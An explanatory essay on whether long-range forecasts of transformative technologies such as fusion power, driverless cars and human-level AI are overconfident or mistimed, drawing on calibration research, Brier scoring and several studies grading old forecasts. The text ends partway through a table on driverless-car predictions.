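# Are forecasts of transformative technology systematically overconfident?

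## What would it mean for these forecasts to be overconfident?

Forecasts of transformative technology are predictions about whether and when a technology will change the economy or daily life as much as electricity or the steam engine did. Common subjects are fusion power, driverless cars and human-level artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people (definitions vary between studies). Critics say that forecasters are too sure of themselves and expect the technology too soon. Some also accuse them of motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion they want or profit from, and some compare their belief to a religious faith.

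Suppose a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance that fusion power will be in use by 2035. Her forecast can go wrong in four ways. She may be too sure, if only half of the events she gives an 80 per cent chance happen. She may be too early, if fusion power arrives in 2050 and her other dates also tend to be too early. She may be too late, if it arrives in 2029 and she had thought anything before 2033 very unlikely. Or her wording may be too vague to score, since "in use" could mean that a test reactor powers a town for one afternoon or that fusion supplies at least a tenth of a country's electricity.

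### Too sure, or wrong in one direction

Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, it should rain on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Forecasts are overconfident if their probabilities are too close to 0 or 100 per cent, or their ranges too narrow, given how accurate they turn out to be. Timing bias is a consistent tendency to expect events too early or too late, regardless of the stated confidence.

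People who doubt a technology can be overconfident as easily as enthusiasts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a mathematical work on eliciting and combining forecasts, describes an expert who assigns a probability of 1 per cent to many events, a tenth of which then happen. The expert would have done better to raise all of those forecasts. Someone who says fusion power will never work is giving it a probability at or near zero, and needs very good evidence for that, as does someone who promises it by 2035.

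Psychologists have used "overconfidence" in several senses, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) sorts into three. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, like a student who believes he got five quiz questions right when he got three. Overplacement is mistakenly believing that one is better than other people. Overprecision is being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate, and this is the sense that matters for a stated probability or a range of dates. To test for it, researchers ask a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and request a range that the person is 90 per cent sure contains the answer. The ranges contain the answer less than half the time.

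Moore and Healy also report that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Overprecision is more consistent. Its size depends on how the question is asked, but it does not reverse into underprecision. Most of this evidence comes from quizzes, so it gives only a tentative reason to expect that engineers and technology analysts will also give ranges that are too narrow. It does not show whether their dates will be too early or too late.

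A hopeful temperament is also different from overconfidence. Moore and Dev (2017) point out in *Overconfidence* that the most widely used test of optimism measures whether people agree with statements such as "In uncertain times, I usually expect the best", without comparing their expectations with what happened. Overconfidence requires that comparison, because a hopeful forecaster who is 95 per cent confident and right 95 times in 100 is not overconfident.

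When all the forecasts in a set take the form "80 per cent by 2035", it can be hard to tell overconfidence from timing bias. If only 55 per cent of the events happen in time, the forecaster may be too sure in general, or she may simply expect things too early. Moore and Healy describe a similar problem in experiments where people state only how sure they are that they picked the right answer, because too much certainty and too high an opinion of one's performance then produce identical results. For technology forecasts, one way to separate overconfidence from timing bias is to look also at the events the forecaster thought unlikely. The figures below are invented.

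| Forecaster | Events rated at 20%: share that happened in time | Events rated at 80%: share that happened in time |
|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 20% | 80% |
| Overconfident, no timing bias | 40% | 60% |
| Expects events too early | 5% | 55% |
| Expects events too late | 45% | 95% |

Suppose two forecasters each give half of their events a 20 per cent chance of happening by a given date and the other half an 80 per cent chance. The first is overconfident but does not lean towards early or late. Half of her events happen by the date, which matches her average forecast of 50 per cent, but more than 20 per cent of the events she rated unlikely happen, and fewer than 80 per cent of those she rated likely. The second forecaster expects events too early, so fewer happen than she predicted in both groups.

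Ranges of dates allow a similar check. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a chart of where each outcome fell within the forecaster's stated distribution. If the ranges are too narrow, the outcomes pile up at both ends and the chart has a U shape. If the forecaster is biased, the chart usually slopes towards one side.

Professional practice does not reliably eliminate overprecision. The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024) reports on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968 for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, an American survey of economists. The forecasters were 53 per cent confident but right only 23 per cent of the time. When they said they were 100 per cent confident, they were right only two-thirds of the time. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the stated uncertainty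 of economists in the same survey matched the size of their errors at shorter horizons, but not beyond one year. The two analyses use different measures, so they need not conflict. Neither concerns new technology, where forecasts often run for decades and the forecaster may get no feedback.

### The Brier score

To compare forecasters, researchers need a single measure of accuracy for a whole set of forecasts. The most common one goes back to a method for checking weather forecasts that Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed at the US Weather Bureau. For yes-or-no events the modern form is

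$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who says 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure.

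Here are ten invented forecasts, each that some technology will be on sale by a given date.

| Technology | Stated probability | On sale by the date? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| B | 0.90 | Yes | 0.01 |
| C | 0.90 | No | 0.81 |
| D | 0.80 | Yes | 0.04 |
| E | 0.80 | No | 0.64 |
| F | 0.20 | No | 0.04 |
| G | 0.20 | Yes | 0.64 |
| H | 0.10 | No | 0.01 |
| I | 0.10 | Yes | 0.81 |
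| J | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 |

The squared gaps add up to 3.005, so the Brier score is 0.30. The forecaster was on the right side of 50 per cent six times out of ten, but she did worse than someone who said 50 per cent every time, who would have scored 0.25. Her four bad misses (C, E, G and I) account for nearly all of the total, and two of them are technologies she had more or less ruled out. If she had said 60 per cent for every forecast she put above 50 per cent, and 40 per cent for every one she put below, she would have scored 0.24.

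This rule penalises false certainty. Brier wrote that a forecaster who enters only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself". If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and reports p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Her report affects only the first term, which is smallest when she reports what she believes. If she believes the chance is 60 per cent, she expects a score of 0.24 for saying so and 0.40 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

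He also gave a real set of ten rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on his scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated but would have scored 0.42. That constant forecast would not have helped anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. To be accurate, a forecaster therefore has to distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones as well as be well calibrated.

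### Single misses and famous blunders

A forecaster who gives fusion power an 80 per cent chance of being in use by 2035 allows a one-in-five chance that it will not be, so a miss would not show that her forecast was wrong. If she made ten independent, perfectly calibrated forecasts at 80 per cent, there would be an 89 per cent chance of at least one miss and about a 12 per cent chance of four or more. Even a record of six out of ten would therefore be weak evidence that she was overconfident. It would be weaker still if the forecasts were related, as technology forecasts usually are, because ten predictions that all depend on cheaper batteries can fail together for one reason. A miss is much stronger evidence against a forecast of 99 per cent, and it shows that a claim of certainty was wrong.

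Another problem with lists of famous blunders is that the compiler picked the cases after seeing how they turned out. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how badly this can mislead. They simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who added a large constant to each of those forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the skilled forecaster had an average error of 0.64, against 2.51 for the extremist. Among the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, however, the extremist did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35 for the skilled forecaster.

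The public selects forecasts in much the same way. Lerch and colleagues note that economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 won a reputation for superior foresight, with little regard to the rest of their forecasts. People who remember only the technologies that transformed daily life will likewise think the boldest enthusiasts were wise and the sceptics foolish, while those who remember only the great disappointments will think the opposite. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that this habit gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. If nobody checks a prediction of upheaval until an upheaval comes, forecasters can earn great credit for predicting one without being penalised for false alarms.

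Lerch and colleagues' remedy is to group forecasts by what the forecaster said rather than by what happened. For technology, that means collecting every prediction that people gave about an 80 per cent chance, including the dull and forgotten ones, and counting how many came true.

### Why old long-range forecasts teach little

Such collections are hard to assemble. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) looked for scored forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found that most arguments on the subject were anecdotal, with one side listing forecasts that looked prescient and the other listing ones that had failed badly. The larger studies he found all had serious limitations.

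The most basic problem is imprecise wording. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked against measurements. A 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 is harder to score. Muehlhauser observes that the growth of the internet makes it true in different decades, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters can get around vague wording by naming a judge in advance and predicting the judge's verdict. The forecasting platform Metaculus named two judges for a question on "low-energy nuclear reactions", a disputed route to cheap energy, with three physicists in reserve in case the two disagreed. Few of the old forecasting exercises did anything similar.

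Precise wording does not make a forecast checkable if the data are missing. Muehlhauser cites a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would pass one million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers found two sources for checking it, but neither had figures for 2000 itself, so the researchers had to guess.

Old dated predictions can reveal timing bias, but on their own they seldom reveal overconfidence, because they rarely state confidence as a number. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right 50 per cent of the time was overconfident if she claimed 90 per cent confidence, but not if she claimed 50. Words such as "possibly" and "likely" do not solve the problem, since people use them for widely different probabilities. The carbon dioxide forecast, for example, could turn out false, but it came with no probability, so nobody can show that its maker was too sure of it.

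A good score also means little without a baseline, because anyone can score well on easy questions. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a simple continuation of the existing trend or with a poll of educated people at the time. Another baseline is the outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases, whereas the inside view reasons from the details of the case itself. The choice of similar cases, called the reference class, is often debatable. For fusion, it might be all new sources of energy or only earlier promises of fusion. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave his experts questions with a fixed list of answers so that he could calculate how well random guessing, his "dart-throwing chimp", would score. Long-range technology forecasters have rarely done this.

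Muehlhauser's other complaints are about how the exercises were designed. Many had no plan for checking the results, so the forecasters had little reason to strive for accuracy. Without randomised trials, researchers could not tell which methods had made some forecasts better than others. Tetlock's work was the best designed, but it did not provide the missing evidence on long-range forecasts. Most questions in his Good Judgment Project, the tournament known for its superforecasters (people with a proven record of high accuracy in such contests), looked one to six months ahead.

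The gaps weaken the case against the forecasters as much as the case for them. None of this proves that long-range forecasting is impossible, nor does Muehlhauser claim it does. Researchers have still graded several large historical collections of forecasts, but they had to decide how to interpret each prediction. Muehlhauser commissioned one such study and was dissatisfied with it, partly because it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first occur around a certain year.

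### What counts as arrival

The phrase "first occurs" is ambiguous for a technology because technologies arrive in stages. Invention creates a new method or capability. Innovation turns the invention into a usable product or application. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through an economy, along with the changes in organisations, skills and law that it requires.

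Suppose that engineers invent fusion power in 2033 by running a reactor that produces more electricity than the plant consumes. The next stage is innovation, in which a company spends some years designing a power station with durable parts and a price it can quote. Adoption begins when an electricity supplier orders one. Diffusion takes even longer because governments have to write licensing rules, colleges have to train operators, and suppliers have to retire old plants or rebuild the grid around new ones. If fusion doesn't supply a tenth of the country's electricity until 2065, a forecaster who expected fusion power by 2035 was right about the invention but thirty years early about its diffusion.

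Whoever scores her forecast has to choose one of these dates, and the choice can determine whether it counts as a success or a failure. Some predictions that seem too early may be sound forecasts of invention that readers mistook for forecasts of widespread use. Others may come from forecasters who predicted the invention correctly but wrongly assumed that widespread use would follow at once. That mistake is to be expected if adoption, rather than invention, sets the pace of progress.

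## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Researchers who have graded large collections of old technology forecasts report success rates from 14 to 76 per cent. Averaging these rates makes little sense because the forecasts differed in difficulty and the graders used different standards for success. Individually, the studies show which kinds of forecast tend to succeed, and one allows a rough test of overconfidence.

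Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions from those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, although even the most recent were about 35 years old by then. People with general technical expertise did little better than others, if at all, and expertise in the particular field made no difference. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

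Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself. Muehlhauser formed a similar impression from his own reading. He writes in *Futurism's Track Record* that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become technically feasible, but have shown little ability to foresee the long-term social consequences or which products would sell. A reader who replied to him gave the example of airships, which engineers built but which never captured cities or sank navies, as people had predicted they would. A forecast of transformative technology is a forecast of effects. Predicting that driverless cars will remake cities is harder than predicting that a car will drive itself, so a hit rate for inventions probably overstates the accuracy of such forecasts.

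### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century.

Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade the list of forecasts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each expert independently rated every forecast from 1 to 5: 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for one that had not happened yet, 4 for one that was simply wrong, and 5 for one that made the expert wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and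 about 45 per cent met that standard.

That cut-off is demanding enough that a forecast would fail if seven judges gave it a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, for an average of 2.125. But the futurist Andy Hines, working alone, got much the same answer with a simpler count. He admits to being a soft grader but tried to be strict. He judged that 49 per cent of the innovations had clearly occurred by the turn of the century and that another 25 per cent had come close.

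The judges gave some of their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, the pervasive use of computers in business, and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining, and inexpensive ground-based missile defence received some of the worst. The judges agreed most on plainly worded forecasts, such as the one about satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills".

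Whether Kahn and Wiener were overconfident also depends on how sure they were. They introduced the list by saying that for each item "a responsible opinion can be found to argue a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive in time, or only that 90 to 95 of them each had a great likelihood of arriving, which Muehlhauser suggests could be a probability of anywhere from 65 to 90 per cent. He concedes that many items are so radical and specific that it is hard to imagine Kahn and Wiener expecting nearly all of them.

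He nevertheless thinks they did, because the book then gives a shorter list of 25 possibilities that Kahn and Wiener called "substantially less likely", which they explained as "even money bets, give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If every item on the short list was less likely than every item on the long one, each of the 100 innovations on the long list must have had a probability above 83 per cent. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since Kahn and Wiener may have meant only that the short list was less likely on the whole.

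Kahn and Wiener's Brier score depends heavily on what probability we read into their forecasts. If they gave every innovation a 90 per cent chance, each of the 45 that arrived adds 0.01 to the total and each of the 55 that did not adds 0.81, for an average of 0.45. Someone who had said 45 per cent for every item would have got a better score, just under 0.25.

| What Kahn and Wiener may have meant | Probability for every item | Brier score if 45 of 100 came true |
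|---|---|---|
| Nearly all will arrive | 90% | 0.45 |
| The lowest figure that the short list allows | 83% | 0.39 |
| A "great likelihood", at its weakest | 65% | 0.29 |
| For comparison: a coin toss | 50% | 0.25 |
| For comparison: the share that came true | 45% | 0.25 |

By Albright's standard, the forecasters were overconfident whatever probability they had in mind, and they would have done better to say 50 per cent for every forecast. If they meant 90 per cent, their error was unusually large. Muehlhauser notes that untrained people answering general-knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty are right about 70 to 80 per cent of the time when they claim to be 90 per cent sure.

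The verdict of overconfidence is less secure if Hines's near misses count as hits, because 74 per cent of the innovations then arrived. A forecaster who said 90 per cent throughout would have scored 0.22, worse than the 0.19 for one who said 74 per cent, but a forecaster who said 65 per cent would have been too cautious. Kahn and Wiener might also object that they were not forecasting, since they wrote that their book did not attempt to "predict" any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser replies that it contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions.

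Even if Kahn and Wiener were wrong to be so sure of these hundred innovations, they may have expected innovations too early rather than been overconfident in general. Their 25 less likely innovations, which Albright did not grade, could help to distinguish the two explanations. Kahn and Wiener would look overconfident if about half of the 25 had arrived by 2000, as the phrase "even money" implies, but too early if hardly any had.

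### What graders accept as success

Albright's judges asked whether an innovation had arrived by a deadline. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also tested whether it arrived close to the predicted date. The study drew on about 300 forecasts and allowed a margin of 30 per cent of the forecast's length on either side, so a prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded only if the event fell between 1997 and 2003. By this rule, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of those looking further ahead.

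The study Muehlhauser commissioned was a follow-up to this one, limited to forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, drew on 16 documents dated 1964 to 2000, including United Nations reports, NASA studies and *The Year 2000*. The forecasts covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Her team found 761 forecasts clear enough to assess and could check 435 of them, of which 152, or 35 per cent, succeeded under the 30 per cent rule. For technology the figure was 47 out of 128, or 37 per cent. Economic forecasts did worst, with 17 successes out of 91. Kahn and Wiener had 12 successes out of 32, close to their score in Albright's assessment despite the different rule.

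It is unclear why long-range technology forecasts had a so much higher success rate here than the 14 per cent that Fye and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Open Philanthropy chose the documents partly for their analytical rigour. Surprisingly, the length of the forecast no longer mattered. Forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded about as often as those of exactly ten, perhaps because the allowed error grows with the forecast's length. A 30-year prediction can miss by nine years in either direction and still count as a success.

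Many of the failures under this rule were forecasts of things that did happen. Mullins excluded 12 extreme cases from her statistical analysis, which left 423 forecasts. Of these, 36 per cent got the date roughly right. She could put a date on the event in 236 cases, or 56 per cent, so about 84 of the predicted events occurred outside the permitted window.

Mullins also tried to provide a baseline. She imagined a guesser who picks a horizon between 1 and 36 years at random, for an event that could fall anywhere in a 59-year period. The permitted window would average about 12 years, so the guesser would succeed about 21 per cent of the time. Muehlhauser found both this baseline and the one Fye and colleagues had used unconvincing. One weakness of Mullins's baseline is that it assumes the event will happen within the 59 years, which was far from certain for many of the real forecasts.

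Her conclusion that every forecasting method beat guessing is too strong. The test assumed that a method was at least as good as guessing and looked for strong evidence that it was worse. Forecasts based on expert opinion succeeded in 10 of 58 cases (17 per cent), which is below the baseline. The shortfall was small enough to be due to chance, so the test did not reject that assumption, but this does not show that the experts beat guessing. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend clearly did, succeeding in 38 of 78 cases.

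Fye and colleagues had found that numerical methods were best at predicting when an event would happen, but that experts were best at predicting whether it would happen at all. In the long-range study, only 19 of the 58 events that experts predicted had occurred at any date, the lowest share for any of the main methods. However, nearly all of these forecasts came from one report, published in 1964 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The RAND forecasters may have chosen hard questions or worded them badly. For instance, they predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dated from 1942. The researchers who assessed this forecast concluded that they had probably misunderstood what the report meant.

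At the other extreme, Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found an average accuracy of 76 per cent. They took 81 forecasts from five 1990s sources that described warfare in or around 2020, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, usually as true or false but sometimes as partly true. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing view, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best.

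Kott and Perconti's standard was easier to meet than the others. They counted a forecast as successful if any technologically advanced country had a complete system that had passed its tests, a product on sale, or a system in experimental use. They chose this rule because armies often wait for a military need before adopting a new technology, and they did not want to confuse engineering progress with the timing of wars. The rule is a fair test of whether forecasters foresaw an innovation, but one working prototype of a robot scout would satisfy it even if no army ever bought one.

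The two authors and their judges were insiders. The authors worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and hoped to learn whether such forecasts could guide research spending. Even so, the assessment was not uniformly generous. At least one of two forecasts had to be wrong, because one forecaster had predicted that electromagnetic guns would be in use on an aerial gunship and another that no ground or air platform would have them.

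Kott and Perconti also describe a small study of forecasts about mental health care. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments and predicted that nine would occur within 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13 of them, or 72 per cent. Tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right only about one time in 20. This is modest evidence that people can foresee some developments three decades ahead, though there were only 18 predictions, all in one area of health care.

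### Why computing was easier to foresee

Forecasters have repeatedly done better on computing than on other technologies. Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* sorted the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast into nine fields. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight fields, which included health, materials, defence and aerospace, at most 50 per cent were correct.

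Kott and Perconti found a similar gap. Forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 87 per cent accuracy, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 65 per cent. They calculated that such a difference was unlikely to be due to chance. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate than the rest, but could not explain the difference from their data.

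Albright suggests that long-running trends are the reason. By 1967 computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily better and cheaper, so a forecaster could extend the trend and ask what it would make possible. Lower costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trend going. Human hibernation had no comparable trend. The success of numerical trend forecasts in Mullins's study fits this account, but neither study proves it. Albright was explaining one list after the fact, and a trend that looks dependable in hindsight may not have looked so at the time.

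Knowing that computing forecasts came true more often would have improved a forecaster's accuracy only slightly. Suppose that 15 of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts concerned computing and communication. Twelve of those would have come true, along with 33 of the other 85. A forecaster who gave each of the 15 a probability of 80 per cent and each of the rest 39 per cent would have had a Brier score of 0.23, against 0.25 for giving all 100 a probability of 45 per cent. To do much better, the forecaster would have had to judge which forecasts within each field were more likely to come true.

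### Grading individual futurists

Estimates of accuracy vary widely for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author who expects technological progress to keep accelerating. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur who admires him, puts his accuracy at 86 per cent, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78 per cent, which Hines says is also Kurzweil's own claim. A sceptical blogger went through the Wikipedia list that Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7 per cent.

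A year or two of leeway accounts for only eight percentage points of that difference. The two men may not have graded exactly the same predictions, but much of the rest probably depends on how generously they read them. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year. A lenient grader might give him some credit because life expectancy did keep rising, while a strict one would point out that it never rose nearly that fast. The blogger, who was strict, also objected that Kurzweil put the current gain at almost half a year annually, when it was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. Extending a trend had worked well for computing in 1967, but Kurzweil exaggerated the life expectancy trend and then assumed that it would speed up.

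The researcher Stuart Armstrong also organised two projects in which volunteers graded predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999. In 2013 they graded his predictions for 2009, and in 2020 they graded those for 2019. The advantage of this approach is that people other than Kurzweil judged a large batch of predictions with a common deadline. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, considered both assessments and called Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". He thought Kurzweil was too aggressive overall but had some notable successes.

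Karnofsky (2022) wanted a broader test because critics had dismissed his concern about advanced AI by arguing that nobody can foresee the distant future. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, he explains that he chose them because they were famous for entertaining stories rather than accurate predictions.

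Arb's researchers collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the non-fiction of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, and searched them for predictions. They scored each prediction for accuracy and for difficulty, which ranged from things everybody already knew to forecasts with no existing trend behind them. Karnofsky looked mainly at predictions 30 years or more ahead. Asimov and Clarke were each right about half the time, and Heinlein about 35 per cent of the time.

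Some of these predictions are as hard to grade as Kurzweil's. Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be "in the works". The first half was correct. For the second, a grader has to decide whether a space agency's long-term plans count. Difficulty ratings are disputable too. Arb lowered its rating for one of Clarke's predictions after Karnofsky had drafted his essay, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

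In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), Arb judged that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky is a little more generous. He was impressed by Asimov, whose predictions were detailed and far from obvious, but less impressed by Clarke's successes, and Heinlein's record seemed bad to him. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were either hard to interpret or very obvious, such as his prediction that there would be no time travel. Heinlein also predicted both that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and that medicine would conquer it, so one of the two predictions had to be correct.

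Karnofsky argues that the writers were guessing with very little effort, and that people who forecast AI today should do better because they weigh evidence and expert opinion. He says even a 50 per cent success rate on hard questions would be enough to take predictions of transformative AI seriously. That is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks long-range forecasts are worthless, but it does not show that extra effort improves them. Wise found that experts had little or no advantage over other people, which gives some reason to doubt that effort helps.

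Individuals' hit rates also depend heavily on how daring their predictions are. The blogger who gave Kurzweil 7 per cent gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent. But Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against people who make bold ones. His perfect score shows that he picks his bets well, but not that he could have predicted in 1967 which of Kahn and Wiener's innovations would arrive.

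### Hit rates and confidence

None of these gradings scored probabilities that the forecasters had stated themselves. Some of the graders even removed what evidence there was about confidence.

| Grading | Result | What the grader did about confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | Fewer than half fulfilled | Reported hit rates only |
| Albright | About 45% accurate | Reported hit rates only; Muehlhauser later inferred the confidence from the book |
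| Fye and colleagues | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond | Measured errors in dates, but not confidence |
| Mullins | 35% within the permitted window | Measured errors in dates; excluded forecasts with words such as "perhaps" |
| Kott and Perconti | 76% average accuracy | Removed the forecasters' caveats |
| Arb Research, for Karnofsky | About 50% for Asimov and Clarke, 35% for Heinlein | Did not assess confidence, since Karnofsky had not asked for it |

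Removing caveats can make a careful forecaster look overconfident. If a forecaster had written that a weapon might be available by 2020 provided that research went well, Kott and Perconti changed this to say that it would be available. They acknowledge that Michael O'Hanlon, one of the forecasters they assessed, had discussed his uncertainties at length. He might have given some of his forecasts a 30 per cent chance, and most of those should have failed. Karnofsky ignored confidence for a different reason. He wanted to know whether the writers he studied could make surprising predictions that came true, and he suspected that people in their day were less encouraged to state their doubts.

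So only the Kahn and Wiener case comes close to testing overconfidence, and it rests on a disputed sentence. The other results could have come from either well-calibrated or poorly calibrated forecasters.

Philip Tetlock measured calibration directly in a project that preceded his forecasting tournament. For *Expert Political Judgment*, experts gave probabilities for events one to 25 years ahead. When he published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, so "long-term" mostly meant three to five years. Accuracy declined towards chance over that span, although Muehlhauser found the decline smaller than others' descriptions had led him to expect. Tetlock asked about matters such as elections, economic growth and defence spending, so his results may be a poor guide to how well people forecast the arrival of technologies such as fusion power.

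## Do forecasters expect new technology too early or too late?

Forecasters have expected some technologies too early, such as fusion power and driverless cars, and others too late, such as cheap solar power. Across many kinds of technology, Fye and colleagues found that forecasters predicted events too late about as often as too early. Their sample came from government documents and other sources, so it was not limited to well-known failures.

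However, a grader can measure the error in a forecast date only after the event happens. Suppose 60 of 100 predicted events have occurred, 30 sooner than forecast and 30 later, and the other 40 are overdue. The errors among the 60 look balanced, but counting the overdue events, forecasters expected 70 of the 100 too soon. In her follow-up study, Mullins could not date nearly half of the predicted events, so the missing cases may matter a lot. The result is reasonable evidence that forecast dates were not consistently too early or too late among predictions that eventually came true, but weak evidence about the rest.

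### Fusion power

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. By 1975 no experiment had come close to producing useful power. In December 2022 an experiment at the National Ignition Facility in California became the first to release more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel, but the lasers drew far more electricity than the fuel released.

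Some of the early dates depended on funding. In 1976 American officials drew up a plan with several levels of funding. At the highest level, a demonstration plant would run by 1990, and at the lowest, there might never be one. Congress did not pay for the faster programmes, so nobody tested the 1990 date.

A fairer test is ITER, the experimental reactor that 35 countries are building in southern France, because it has had official schedules. The first called for operation in the mid-2010s. According to *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, the target later moved to 2025 and is now 2034, about 18 years after the original date. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER ?* puts the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, at 2033 or later. The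 size of the delay depends on the milestone, since the same article reports that the date for running the magnets at full energy slipped by only three years, from 2033 to 2036.

The latest postponement came from faulty pipes and had little to do with the physics of fusion. In late 2021, engineers testing for leaks found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield. Sözcü reports that bending and welding had stressed the pipes, and that chlorine left over from silver plating had worsened the cracking. The project decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and had to lift out a section of the reactor already installed. The delay added about €5 billion to the cost.

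In July 2026, builders installed the sixth of the nine sections of ITER's reactor core, almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The last of the vacuum vessel sectors that Europe had to supply was complete by October, World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports. But the schedule the builders beat had already delayed the reactor's start by eight or nine years, and ITER is an experiment that will not supply electricity to the grid.

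Private companies have promised to be faster, but none is selling fusion electricity yet. Techniques de l'Ingénieur counts 66 private fusion projects worldwide as of February 2026. That month the American start-up Helion became the first private company to demonstrate measurable fusion of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and reported a plasma temperature of 150 million degrees. Helion had promised commercial power before 2030. Worrall (2026) claims in *Helion Admits Technical Problems are Delaying their Nuclear Fusion Timetable* that the company has conceded a delay, but he was writing on a blog that mocks such promises, so his account needs confirming.

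### Driverless cars

Predictions about driverless cars had shorter deadlines, so their results are already in.

| Year made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google: ordinary people will experience driverless cars within five years | Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, gave selected members of the public rides in 2017 with an employee at the wheel, and opened rides without a driver to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
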